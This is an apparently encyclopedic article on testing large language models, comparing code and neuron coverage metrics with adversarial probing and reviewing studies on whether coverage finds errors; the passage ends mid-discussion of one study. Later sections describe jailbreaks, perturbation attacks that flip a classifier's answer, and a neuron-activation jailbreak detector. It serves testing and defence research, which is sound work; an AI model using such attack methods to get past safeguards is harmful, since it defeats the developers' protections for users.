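# Prompt coverage metrics and adversarial probing for testing large language models

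## What it means to test a language model thoroughly

Prompt coverage metrics and adversarial probing are two ways to test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. A coverage metric measures how thoroughly a set of prompts exercises a model or the requirements it must meet. Adversarial probing generates prompts intended to make the model fail. Coverage comes from ordinary software engineering, where a programmer can see exactly what the score counts.

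### Tests and coverage in ordinary software

A test consists of an input, a program that runs on it, the output, and an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. The oracle can be a rule, a reference answer, a person or another program. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it should return false, and a test can check this only if its oracle has the right answer. For most real programs, nobody has the answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Researchers call this the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys ways around it, such as formal specifications and comparison with earlier versions of a program. When none of these is adequate, a person has to judge the output.

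A test suite is the set of inputs used in a test, with their expected results where there are any. One common way to assess a suite is a coverage criterion: a rule that lists the items a suite should exercise and says when each counts as exercised. The coverage score is the share of those items that the suite has exercised. For statement coverage the items are the program's statements, and a statement counts as soon as one test runs it. The leap-year function has five (the % sign gives the remainder after division):

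```
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:        # 1
        return True            # 2
    if year % 100 == 0:        # 3
        return False           # 4
    return year % 4 == 0       # 5
```

The input 2024 runs statements 1, 3 and 5, for a score of 3/5, or 60%. Adding the input 1900 also runs statement 4 and raises the score to 80%. Adding 2000 runs statement 2 and raises the score to 100%.

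A score of 80% shows that no test has run statement 2, so this suite could not have exposed the mistake if the programmer had typed "False" there. The tester learns much less from a score of 100%. If statement 5 contained a 2 instead of the 4, all three tests would still pass, with every statement run and both "if" conditions tried both ways, yet the function would classify 2022 as a leap year. That wrong answer is a failure, one observed output that breaks a stated requirement. The mistyped 2 is the defect, the repeatable weakness that produces failures in use. Statement coverage also doesn't measure the oracle, so a suite that ran the three years and checked nothing would also score 100%.

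### How well coverage predicts the finding of defects

Coverage could still be a useful sign if suites with higher scores tended to find more defects. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined this in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, using five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests, 1,000 at each of several sizes per program. They then used a tool to plant small errors in the programs, similar to writing 2 in place of 4, and counted how many of the altered versions, known as mutants, each suite caught.

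Across suites of all sizes, those with higher coverage tended to catch more mutants. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.81 and 0.95 for statement coverage and the share of all mutants caught. But larger suites both run more code and catch more mutants, and among suites of equal size the correlation was typically low to moderate. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero. For Apache POI, a library that handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps to locate under-tested code but is a poor target for test quality.

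Holmes later co-wrote a criticism of this method. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, point out that nobody builds a suite by drawing a fixed number of tests at random, so correlations among such suites are a poor guide to practice. They also describe a statistical trap in studies that ask whether each suite detects one particular fault, yes or no. If a share p of the suites detect the fault, its correlation with a normally distributed coverage score cannot exceed

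r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The ceiling is about 0.8 when half the suites detect the fault and 0.58 when nine in ten do, so even a perfect link can look moderate. (The 2014 study counted shares of mutants, so this particular ceiling does not apply to it.) Chen and colleagues instead picked tests one at a time, keeping each only if it added coverage. On 231 real faults, suites built this way had a higher average chance of detection than equally large random ones.

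Data from released software are less encouraging. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises a study by Kochhar and colleagues, which compared the test coverage of 100 open-source Java projects with the bugs reported after release and found no significant correlation. That result is hard to interpret, since a popular project may collect more bug reports however well its developers test it.

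In the latest reply, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write over 100,000 tests for Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, those whose tests covered more branches also tended to catch more of the real bugs (r = 0.86 across models). Suite size was at most a weak factor. Among suites from the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2, and when the models worked from the buggy code, it was weak everywhere. One example shows why coverage was a poor guide with buggy code. A method for comparing texts wrongly reported two equal texts as different, and a model that read this code wrote a test asserting that they should be different. The test added to coverage because it ran the faulty code, but it could not catch the bug because it expected the wrong result.

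A coverage score can also saturate, which means that nearly every suite reaches it and it stops being informative. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), line coverage clustered near 100% while the share of mutants caught varied widely, and the correlation between the two was 0.11. On this evidence, a high score is weak evidence that a suite is good, though a low score is still a good reason to write more tests and coverage is still a sensible way to choose them.

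### Why the idea does not carry over to a language model

The code that runs an LLM is mostly repeated arithmetic, and nearly all of it runs on every prompt. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested earlier neural networks, mainly for images, and found that one randomly chosen input was enough for 100% code coverage in most of them. The differences between answers depend on the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training.

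A neural network is a stack of layers, each containing many small computing units called neurons. In the standard form that Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, give, a neuron takes the outputs a₁, a₂, … of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b called the bias, and passes the sum through a function σ:

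a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b).

The result a is the neuron's activation. A common choice of σ, called ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. With weights 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 0.3, incoming values of 2 and 1 give 0.5 × 2 − 2 × 1 + 0.3 = −0.7, so the activation is 0. Incoming values of 3 and 0.2 give an activation of 1.4. An LLM first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents each token by a long vector of activations, called the layer's hidden state. For a prompt x, a_{l,i}(x) is the activation of neuron i in layer l, and h_l(x) is the hidden state.

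A neural network has no equivalent of a branch that a test either takes or misses. As Usman and colleagues observe, almost every test exercises almost every neuron, and behaviour changes because the activations differ in size. Counting neurons as "covered" therefore requires choosing a threshold, and the score depends on that choice. A programmer who reads statement 2 of the leap-year function can see that the year 2000 will reach it, but a tester can seldom tell from a neuron's weights which prompt would raise its activation, or whether that would matter to any user.

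The number of possible inputs is another difficulty. The leap-year function repeats every 400 years, so 400 tests cover every case. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens, and real prompts can be far longer. Most of these strings are gibberish, but there is no list of the meaningful ones.

Outputs also vary when the prompt stays the same. An LLM produces a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one at random. Setting a parameter called temperature to 0 makes it always take the most likely token, which in theory removes the randomness. Commercial services still return different answers at that setting, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 gave distinct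 outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, both models from 2024. The causes are largely outside the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces such differences to rounding, which changes with the number and type of processors and with how many requests the server handles together. In the experiments for *Dating the Model* (2026), a model gave identical outputs across runs once the date in its hidden instructions stayed the same. A tester who uses a model through a company's service usually can't control the processors, the grouping of requests or the hidden instructions.

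A single passing run is weak evidence that a model handles a prompt reliably. If a prompt produces a failure in 5% of runs, ten runs will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Statement coverage counts a line as covered after one execution. Under the same rule, this prompt would count as tested after one run, which has a 95% chance of missing the failure.

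Testers also need an oracle, a way to decide whether an answer is acceptable. This is difficult for a request such as summarising a letter, which has many acceptable answers, and people may disagree about which they are. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, recommends checking relations between answers. For example, if a model classifies a film review as positive, it should still do so after a tester paraphrases the review. This requires no reference answer, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning and cause a false alarm. Many testers use a second language model, known as a judge, as the oracle, but the judge also makes errors. Mughal and Bilal, writing about oracles for ordinary software, distinguish how a verdict is obtained from what it is based on. The same distinction applies here, because "LLM as a judge" describes how someone obtained a verdict but doesn't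 specify whether the verdict is based on a written policy or only on what the judge learned in training.

Terragni also notes that a failing test of an LLM does not point to a line of code. The cause may lie among billions of weights. A defect in an LLM is therefore a pattern in its behaviour, such as a tendency to give out private records when the user claims to be a relative. A single failure is only initial evidence of such a pattern.

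### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage for LLMs can mean any of three quantities. Suppose a public library's chat assistant has four written rules: answer in the user's language, take opening hours from a supplied table, stay under 100 words, and never disclose what someone has borrowed.

Interior coverage measures how much of the model's network the prompts activate. Pei and colleagues introduced the original version, neuron coverage, as the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one input. Measuring it requires access to the model's internal values (white-box access), which users of most commercial models lack. Neuron coverage is attractive because a network has a definite number of neurons, so the total to cover is known. But that total has no evident connection with the library's rules, and a few hundred varied questions about opening hours might achieve high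 coverage.

Prompt-space coverage is how widely a test suite's prompts range over what people could type. Three hundred questions about opening hours would score poorly on any sensible measure of it. Google's guide for developers, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, recommends varying the length, vocabulary and phrasing of prompts and including a broad range of topics under each policy. Testers can assess this kind of coverage with black-box access, where they see only prompts and answers. Nobody can compute the share of all possible prompts that a suite has sampled, so metrics either measure how different the prompts are from one another or first divide the space into categories that somebody has to choose.

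Requirement coverage counts how many written requirements the suite checks. If those 300 tests verify only the hours and the length of the answers, they check two of the four rules, or 50%. Four prompts with suitable oracles could reach 100% and still leave nearly every topic and phrasing untried. Unlike the other two scores, this one has the oracle built in, since a rule counts only if a test verifies it. It does not account for any rule that the library forgot to write down. There is some early evidence that such scores relate to defects. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026), tests that covered more of a programming task's written prompt found more faults in the resulting code, though the advantage disappeared in larger suites.

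### Searching for failures

An adversarial probe is an input that a person or program creates to make the model fail. Some probes are openly hostile, such as jailbreaks, which get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Google's guide also includes innocent-looking questions on sensitive subjects such as health or religion. It contrasts both kinds with ordinary evaluation, where developers try to make the test data resemble what users will send. Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of probes (or attack goals) that a judge or person counts as having caused a failure. Because probes deliberately over-represent inputs likely to cause failures, a rate of 30% does not mean that about 30% of users' conversations will go wrong.

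In adversarial probing, one confirmed failure is a result, however much remains untried. Coverage metrics show what remains untried, whether or not the model has failed any test so far. Testing can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other. A test suite may cover every item on its list with easy prompts that the model handles well. A probe generator may report 500 successes that are all rewordings of the same trick, and 500 unsuccessful attempts may also have all used the same approach.

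Pei and colleagues reasoned in 2017 that high coverage alone might trigger few errors, while searching only for errors might keep turning up the same underlying cause. Their program therefore altered an input step by step to activate more neurons and, at the same time, to make several networks built for the same task disagree. The disagreement served as the oracle, since at least one of the networks had to be wrong.

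The two aims also differ in when a tester can stop. Testing for coverage ends when the criterion is met, even if that proves little, while a search that has found nothing can always continue. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that there is no widely accepted standard for when a test suite is sufficient for agents, meaning LLMs that carry out tasks with software tools. Teams decide for each project, using lists of edge cases, groups of typical queries or a failure rate they will accept.

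## How coverage of a model's neurons is computed

### Neuron coverage in DeepXplore

Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced with their program DeepXplore, is the share of neurons that at least one input activates above a threshold t. If a_n(x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, N the set of neurons and T the test suite, the score is

NC(T) = |{n in N : a_n(x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

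where the vertical bars count the members of a set. (The formula in the paper asks for every input to pass the threshold, but its text makes clear that one is enough.) In the paper's small example, a photograph of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, for a score of 62.5%.

Pei and colleagues reasoned that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input, such as a wheel or a nose, so a neuron that no test has activated would represent a rule that no test has tried. Their evidence came from a network of 268 neurons that classifies handwritten digits, in which a typical image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for images of different digits. This shows that different kinds of input activate different neurons, but not that each neuron corresponds to one rule.

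DeepXplore's search for errors, which combines this score with disagreement between networks, starts from an input that all the networks assign to the same class c. The program picks one of the networks, j, and one neuron n that no test has yet covered, and changes the input x to increase

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁F_j(x)[c] + λ₂a_n(x),

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The first two terms push network j to disagree with the others, and the last one activates the chosen neuron. One search produced a slightly darker photograph of a road on which a driving network steered right, into the guardrail, instead of left. In the first of three trials on handwritten digits, switching on the last term raised neuron coverage only from 69.4% to 70.6%. The images that caused disagreement became more varied, but there were fewer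 of them (776 instead of 871).

Many researchers have since built on this idea. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers and found that testers use coverage to judge a test suite, to generate new inputs, and to choose which inputs to pay people to label. Testers who generate inputs to increase coverage assume that they are more likely to find errors if they explore more of a network's internal behaviour.

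### Criteria based on ranges and rankings

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a general form for these scores. A criterion divides the network into a set U of units, each consisting of one or more neurons. A function φ turns the values that a unit takes over the whole suite into one number, and the score is the average:

coverage(T) = (1/|U|) Σ_{u in U} φ(values of u on T).

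For neuron coverage, each unit is a single neuron, and φ is 1 if its highest activation passes the threshold and 0 otherwise.

That φ treats an activation just above the threshold and one ten times as large as the same. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, therefore recorded the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on the network's training data, low_n and high_n. Their k-multisection coverage divides the range between the two into k equal sections and makes each section an item to cover:

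KMNC(T) = (number of sections reached, over all neurons) / (k × |N|).

A test shows new behaviour when a neuron takes a value in a section of its usual range that no earlier test reached. Each test can reach at most one of a neuron's k sections, so a suite of s tests can score at most s/k. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 images through two large networks with k = 10,000, which made the highest possible score 50%. The actual scores were 13.5% and 22.8%.

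Boundary coverage measures how many of the regions outside the neurons' usual activation ranges a test suite reaches. Each neuron has two such regions, one below low_n and one above high_n, and the score is the share of all 2|N| regions reached. Strong-activation coverage uses only the |N| upper regions. Both metrics count an activation as new behaviour only if it is more extreme than any the neuron produced on the training data. Ma and colleagues expected some defects to lie in these rarely visited outer regions.

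Top-k coverage counts a neuron as covered once it is among the k most active neurons in its layer on at least one test. A related measure, top-k patterns, combines the k most active neurons from every layer into one pattern per test and counts the distinct patterns.

### A worked example

Suppose that the library's chat assistant had only four neurons, all in one layer, and that each had ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data. Prompt A is a question about when the library opens on Saturday, prompt B about when it closes on Sunday, and prompt C about what a neighbour has borrowed. The activations are:

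| Neuron | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 1.30 |

With a threshold of 0.25, prompt A covers neurons 1 and 2, so neuron coverage is 50%. Prompt B adds no neurons, and prompt C adds neurons 3 and 4, which raises coverage to 100%. With a threshold of 0.75, prompt A covers only neuron 1, prompt B again adds none, and prompt C adds only neuron 4, so the three prompts together reach 50% coverage.

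For k-multisection coverage with k = 4, each neuron's range is divided into four sections: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1. Prompt A reaches one section for each neuron, or 4 of 16. Prompt B reaches the same four. Prompt C reaches one new section for each of neurons 1, 2 and 3, which raises coverage to 7/16, or 44%. Prompt C's value of 1.30 for neuron 4 is outside the range, so it doesn't count towards this metric, but it gives a boundary coverage of 1/8 and a strong-activation coverage of 1/4.

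With k = 10, prompt B does count as new, because 0.92 and 0.84 fall into different tenths of the range, as do 0.18 and 0.22. The three prompts together reach 9 of 40 sections. Under this finer score, two questions that the library would probably consider the same kind of test count as different. All of these scores would be the same whether the assistant refused to answer prompt C or disclosed the neighbour's loans, because none of them involves an oracle.

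### Criteria based on relations between neurons

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, objected to treating neurons separately. A neuron below the threshold can still affect the output, and neurons in the same layer often rise and fall together. Their criterion, neural coverage or NLC, uses whole layers as its units and needs no threshold. For each pair of neurons i and j in a layer, it takes the covariance over the test suite,

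c_ij = mean of (a_i − mean of a_i)(a_j − mean of a_j),

which is far from zero when the two vary together. When i and j are the same neuron, this is the neuron's variance. NLC averages the absolute values over all pairs in a layer of m_l neurons and adds up the layers:

NLC(T) = Σ_l (1/m_l²) Σ_{i,j} |c_ij|.

A prompt counts as triggering new behaviour if it spreads the activations more widely. Using only neurons 1 and 4 from the example, prompts A and B together score 0.0009, and adding prompt C raises the score to 0.19.

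Unlike the scores based on thresholds or sections, NLC can fall when tests are added to the suite. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, give the example of a neuron whose activations on two tests are 10 and −10, with a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, though no tests have been removed. Yuan and colleagues had foreseen this and updated the score only when it increased. The result then depends on the order of the tests. Running 5 and −5 before 10 and −10 gives 62.5, but the reverse order gives 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the order lowered scores by up to 10.42%.

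NLC also has no maximum, so it gives testers neither a percentage nor a target score at which to stop. Yuan and colleagues suggest that when the score stops rising, the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. Kim and colleagues do not accept NLC as a coverage criterion but agree that it could guide a program that generates tests. NLC is better understood as a measure of how varied a test suite is, since it has no list of items for the tests to exercise.

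Causality-aware coverage does have such a list, namely the connections between neurons in neighbouring layers. Ji, in *DL_CC*, the page for the criterion's code, argues that earlier criteria do not represent how one neuron influences the next. Ren and colleagues describe the calculation for a connection from neuron x to neuron y. The other neurons that feed into y, v₁ to v_k, may vary along with x and so obscure its effect. Each of them therefore gets a weight,

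α_i = |cov(v_i, x)| / Σ_j |cov(v_j, x)|,

and the program shrinks v_i to (1 − α_i)v_i, so that the neurons most closely tied to x shrink most. It then recalculates y and tests whether the result is statistically independent of x. If it is not, the connection counts as covered, and the score is the share of connections covered. New behaviour is thus an influence of one neuron on another that earlier tests had not made visible. An uncovered connection may still matter to the model, because its effect may only have been too weak or too rare in this suite to pass the test.

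### What counts as a neuron in a language model

Researchers developed these criteria mostly on image networks, and applying them to an LLM requires further choices. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In the version that Ren and colleagues describe, the feed-forward part turns a token's vector h into

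σ(hW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and b₁ and b₂ are biases. Only the inner values, σ(hW₁ + b₁), are neurons in the ordinary sense of a weighted sum passed through σ.

Ren and colleagues count these inner values, the final output of the feed-forward part, and the output of the attention part both before and after its last multiplication by weights. They leave out the queries, keys and values, which are intermediate vectors used to calculate attention. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) instead score the attention and feed-forward outputs separately. Two studies can therefore report "neuron coverage" of the same model while counting different values. Most of these outputs have not passed through σ, so they can be negative, and a value of 0 does not mean that a unit is switched off.

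A prompt of 40 tokens gives each neuron 40 activations, which the tester has to reduce to one. Ren and colleagues average over all the input tokens, much as testers of image networks average over positions in a picture. Zhou and colleagues use the last token of the prompt. In the models they tested, each token has access only to the tokens before it, so only the last can reflect the whole prompt. That reason does not apply to BERT, one of the models Ren and colleagues tested, because every token in BERT has access to all the others.

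Whether a neuron counts as covered can depend on whether the tester averages its activations over all tokens or uses only the last one. If its activations on four tokens are 0.1, 1.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the last value is 0.1. At a threshold of 0.25, the neuron is covered if the tester uses the average but not if the tester uses the last value. At 0.75, it isn't covered either way, although its activation reached 1.7 on one token. The tester also has to decide whether to include the tokens of the answer, since the model calculates new activations for each token it writes.

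### What the criteria cost

Ren and colleagues worked out how the amount of computation grows for each criterion, excluding running the model on the test suite. In this table, m is the number of neurons in the model, n the number in one layer, s the number of tests and r the number of training texts used to find the ranges.

| Criterion | Values to store | Steps of calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | m | s × m |
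| k-multisection | (2 + k) × m | s × k × m, plus r × m for the ranges |
| Strong activation | 3 × m | s × m, plus r × m for the ranges |
| NLC | n² per layer | about s × n²/2 per layer |
| Sign-sign | m, plus one per connection | s × (s − 1) × m² |
| Combinations of g neurons | at least 2^g for each group | s × g for each group |
| Paths through d layers | 2^d for each path | s × d for each path |

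Sign-sign coverage, from *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), adapts a criterion used for safety-critical software. A pair of tests meets it if exactly one neuron in a layer changes sign between them and a chosen neuron in the next layer also changes sign. With 5,000 prompts, there are about 25 million ordered pairs to compare. Two ordinary prompts will also seldom differ in the sign of only one neuron in a layer of thousands.

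For the last two criteria in the table, the number of items to cover grows exponentially. Combinatorial coverage requires every group of g neurons in a layer to show all 2^g patterns of on and off. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the length of the hidden state in Llama 2 7B, this makes about 34 million items for groups of two and 92 billion for groups of three. Path coverage applies the same rule to chains that take one neuron from each of d successive layers, which makes (2n)^d items when each layer has n neurons. With 4,096 neurons per layer, there are 67 million items for two layers and 550 billion for three, and each further layer multiplies the total by 8,192. Ren and colleagues excluded both criteria for this reason.

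Causality-aware coverage avoids this growth, but Zhou and colleagues say it takes hundreds of times as long to compute as neuron coverage, and they left it out. Ren and colleagues made it practical to compute by measuring only three layers.

Some criteria need activation ranges, and finding these means running the model on its training data. Zhou and colleagues ruled out k-multisection, boundary and strong-activation coverage because this would take too long. The hidden states for 8,000 queries, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data, filled 5.2 terabytes. Keeping only the lowest and highest values saves space but not time. Ren and colleagues did use these criteria, on models they had fine-tuned for particular tasks. The training sets for the classification tasks contained 25,000 to 550,000 texts. Ranges from such a set show what is usual for the task, which may be a small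 part of what the model can do.

Estimating neurons' activation ranges from a small sample makes ordinary inputs look unusual. If s tests and r training examples are drawn from the same source, the chance that a neuron's highest activation occurs among the tests is s/(r + s). With 10,000 tests and 60,000 training images, this is 14.3%. Ma and colleagues measured strong-activation coverage of 13.5% and 14.9% for two digit networks with these numbers of images, though their other networks scored well above the formula's prediction. If the ranges came from only 5,000 texts, a suite of 5,000 ordinary prompts from the same source would score about 50%.

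### Saturation and the choice of threshold

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) notes that a small number of inputs can saturate neuron coverage. This happens because a neuron stays covered once any input raises its activation above the threshold. If each prompt independently has a probability p of activating a neuron, the chance that at least one of s prompts covers it is 1 − (1 − p)^s. For a neuron that 1% of prompts activate, this chance is 63% after 100 prompts and over 99% after 500.

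Ren and colleagues measured how the threshold affects coverage, using 5,000 texts per task. For BERT, a Google model from 2018, average neuron coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0.25, 99.9% at 0.50 and 83% at 0.75. For Llama 2, it was 96.6%, 60.3% and 37.1% at the same thresholds. At the lowest threshold, no further test could have raised BERT's score, even if it exposed new failures. Coverage can also drop abruptly between thresholds. Usman and colleagues found that coverage of ResNet20, an image network, fell from 99.2% at 0.50 to 14.0% at 0.75, while coverage of the smaller LeNet-1 fell only from 31.0% to 23.8%.

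No single threshold suits all models, because the typical size of activations differs. Zhou and colleagues chose 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 50 for the four models they tested. Activations in Llama 2 also become larger and more spread out from the early blocks to the late ones, so a threshold that is hard to reach in one block may be easy in another. Pei and colleagues had dealt with such differences by rescaling each layer's activations on each input,

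a′ = (a − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest activations in the layer. But the most active neuron then always gets a 1, so every layer has a covered neuron on every input. A single extreme value also pushes all the others towards 0. If a fifth neuron with an activation of 50 joined the layer in the worked example, the rescaled value of neuron 1 on prompt A would fall from 1 to 0.02.

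Finer criteria saturate more slowly. For LeNet-1, Usman and colleagues found a k-multisection coverage of 95% with k = 10 and 60% with k = 1,000. But a criterion can be so fine that each new input raises the score by one, and the score then measures only the size of the test suite. Ma and colleagues found 4,999 top-k patterns for 5,000 images in two large image networks. Zhou and colleagues found 1,500 patterns for 1,500 queries in Llama 2's attention outputs, even with k = 1. Testers therefore have to tune these settings for each model, but Yuan and colleagues found that earlier work gave hardly any guidance on how.

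## Whether neuron coverage finds errors in language models

### The dispute over image classifiers

Pei and colleagues recommended neuron coverage partly because it is harder to satisfy than code coverage. In three networks that read handwritten digits, the 10,000 images of the standard test set activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons. However, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites other researchers' experiments in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%, and reports that unusual behaviour remained to be found beyond that point. The thresholds and the networks probably account for much of the difference in coverage.

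Later studies tested whether coverage is related to errors. Most used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the network's answer. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) summarises two early critiques. Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of ordinary images in it that the network misclassified. Dong and colleagues examined 100 networks and found that high coverage did not reliably go with robustness, the ability to keep the right answer when an input changes slightly. The coverage metrics correlated with one another, so switching metrics would probably not have helped.

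Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried coverage on a more practical task, detecting people in photographs of crowds. Their program altered photographs, for example by changing the brightness, and collected those on which the detector did much worse. Retraining the detector on these photographs improved its precision by an average of 26% to 64%, depending on the kind of alteration. In some runs, the program collected a photograph only if it also raised coverage, but the researchers found no evidence that this requirement helped.

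A program that searches for failures can also use the network's gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the error. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, compared this approach with coverage-guided search on nine networks, repeating and extending a study by Yan and colleagues. The gradient methods found more failures. Retraining a network on images that had raised coverage improved it no more than retraining it on images that had not. Yang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Harel-Canada and colleagues changed a gradient method to seek higher coverage as well and found that this made it worse at producing adversarial examples.

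One result favoured the coverage-driven search, which found different defects from the gradient methods. Retraining on images from either approach did not repair the defects found by the other. Yan and colleagues thought this was because the coverage-driven program could also rotate and blur images, but Yang and colleagues found the same result after restricting the program to the kinds of change that gradient methods can make. A team might therefore want both kinds of generator, although the difference may not come from the coverage score itself.

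Supporters of coverage replied that the early criteria were too crude. Yuan and colleagues tested their alternative, NLC, by deciding in advance which of two test suites should score higher. For example, they expected 10,000 ordinary images to outscore 1,000 images altered with an attack method without changing the network's answers. Only NLC gave that order. Kim and colleagues dispute the expectation because images altered in this way lie closer to the point where the network changes its answer, so they may be good tests. When Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a network, the ordinary test set exposed 44 of them and an altered version of the set exposed 46. This negligible difference doesn't support the idea that the altered images are weaker tests. Kim and colleagues also found that a network's last layer contributed over 89% of its NLC score, although the criterion should reflect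 every layer.

They argue more generally that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. A suite made up entirely of attacks may expose many failures but leave ordinary inputs untested, so it could deserve a low coverage score. A metric might therefore be useful even if adversarial examples do not raise it, which weakens some of the criticism of coverage. Kim and colleagues recommend judging a criterion by real or planted faults, or by whether it helps a generator find failures.

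Some of the early critics used activations to estimate a network's accuracy. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, whose authors include Li, starts with a large collection of unlabelled inputs from the setting where a network will be used. A program picks a small sample whose activations in the last hidden layer are distributed like those of the whole collection. People label only that sample, and the network's accuracy on it serves as the estimate for the rest. This needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. The method differs from a search for failures because it aims for a typical sample rather than an unusual one.

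### Telling attacks from ordinary queries

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage finds errors in language models, with jailbreaks as the errors. Their four models ranged from 125 million weights (OPT-125M) to 27 billion (Gemma 2 27B). They started with a suite of 1,500 ordinary queries and measured how much the coverage scores rose when they added 500 more. In the attention outputs, neuron coverage rose by an average of 3.2% of its original value with paraphrases of queries already in the suite, and by 15.2% with jailbreaks. In the feed-forward outputs, it rose by only 3.0% with jailbreaks.

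Jailbreaks therefore activate some neurons that ordinary queries do not, but the experiment cannot show why. Many jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in long, peculiar instructions, which would make them unusual even if they were harmless. Zhou and colleagues did not try adding 500 new ordinary queries, so they could not separate the effect of an attack from that of any unfamiliar text. Two of the models, OPT-125M and Pythia 12B, had no safety training to bypass, yet jailbreaks raised their coverage too, by 7.9% and 24.1%. Zhou and colleagues suggest unusual templates as a possible reason.

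They also built a jailbreak detector, a small neural network that classifies a query from the number of active neurons in each of the model's blocks (12 numbers for OPT-125M). They trained it on 2,500 ordinary queries and 2,500 jailbreaks. Its accuracy averaged 93.61% over three models and six sets of test queries, while a common filter that flags improbable text scored below 50%. The detector's lowest accuracy on any set was 77%, for Pythia 12B on attacks that append a computer-generated string to the request.

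This is a good result for a detector, but it does not show that neuron coverage measures whether a test suite is adequate. The detector classifies one query at a time, but adequacy depends on the whole suite, including what it leaves out. If one suite contained 500 rewordings of a single jailbreak and another contained 500 different jailbreaks, an accurate detector would flag nearly every query in both, so its results would give a tester no reason to prefer the second suite.

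The detector also uses only the number of active neurons in each block, whereas neuron coverage depends on which neurons are active. If two queries each activate 900 neurons in every block but have none in common, the detector receives the same input for both, while the second query adds 900 neurons per block to the coverage of the first. The detector was also trained on attacks that people had already collected, while a test suite should expose failures that nobody has seen yet. A model that refuses a jailbreak has passed the test, so detecting a jailbreak is different from finding a failure.

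### Separating errors from novelty

Ren and colleagues designed their 2026 study to separate the effect of errors from the effect of new inputs. For each classification task, they took 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from every class. They made two altered versions of this set, each containing 5,000 new texts. For the first, they changed letters or words in ways that left the model's answer the same. For the second, they used attack programs that make similar small changes until the answer becomes wrong. In one example, the model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" had no effect, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the model call two different questions equivalent.

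Adding the second set to the originals raised nearly every score. On Llama 2, boundary coverage (the share of regions outside the neurons' usual ranges that the suite reaches) rose from 45.0% to 67.5% with one of the attack programs. The harmless changes raised it almost as much, so the increase alone doesn't show that boundary coverage detects errors.

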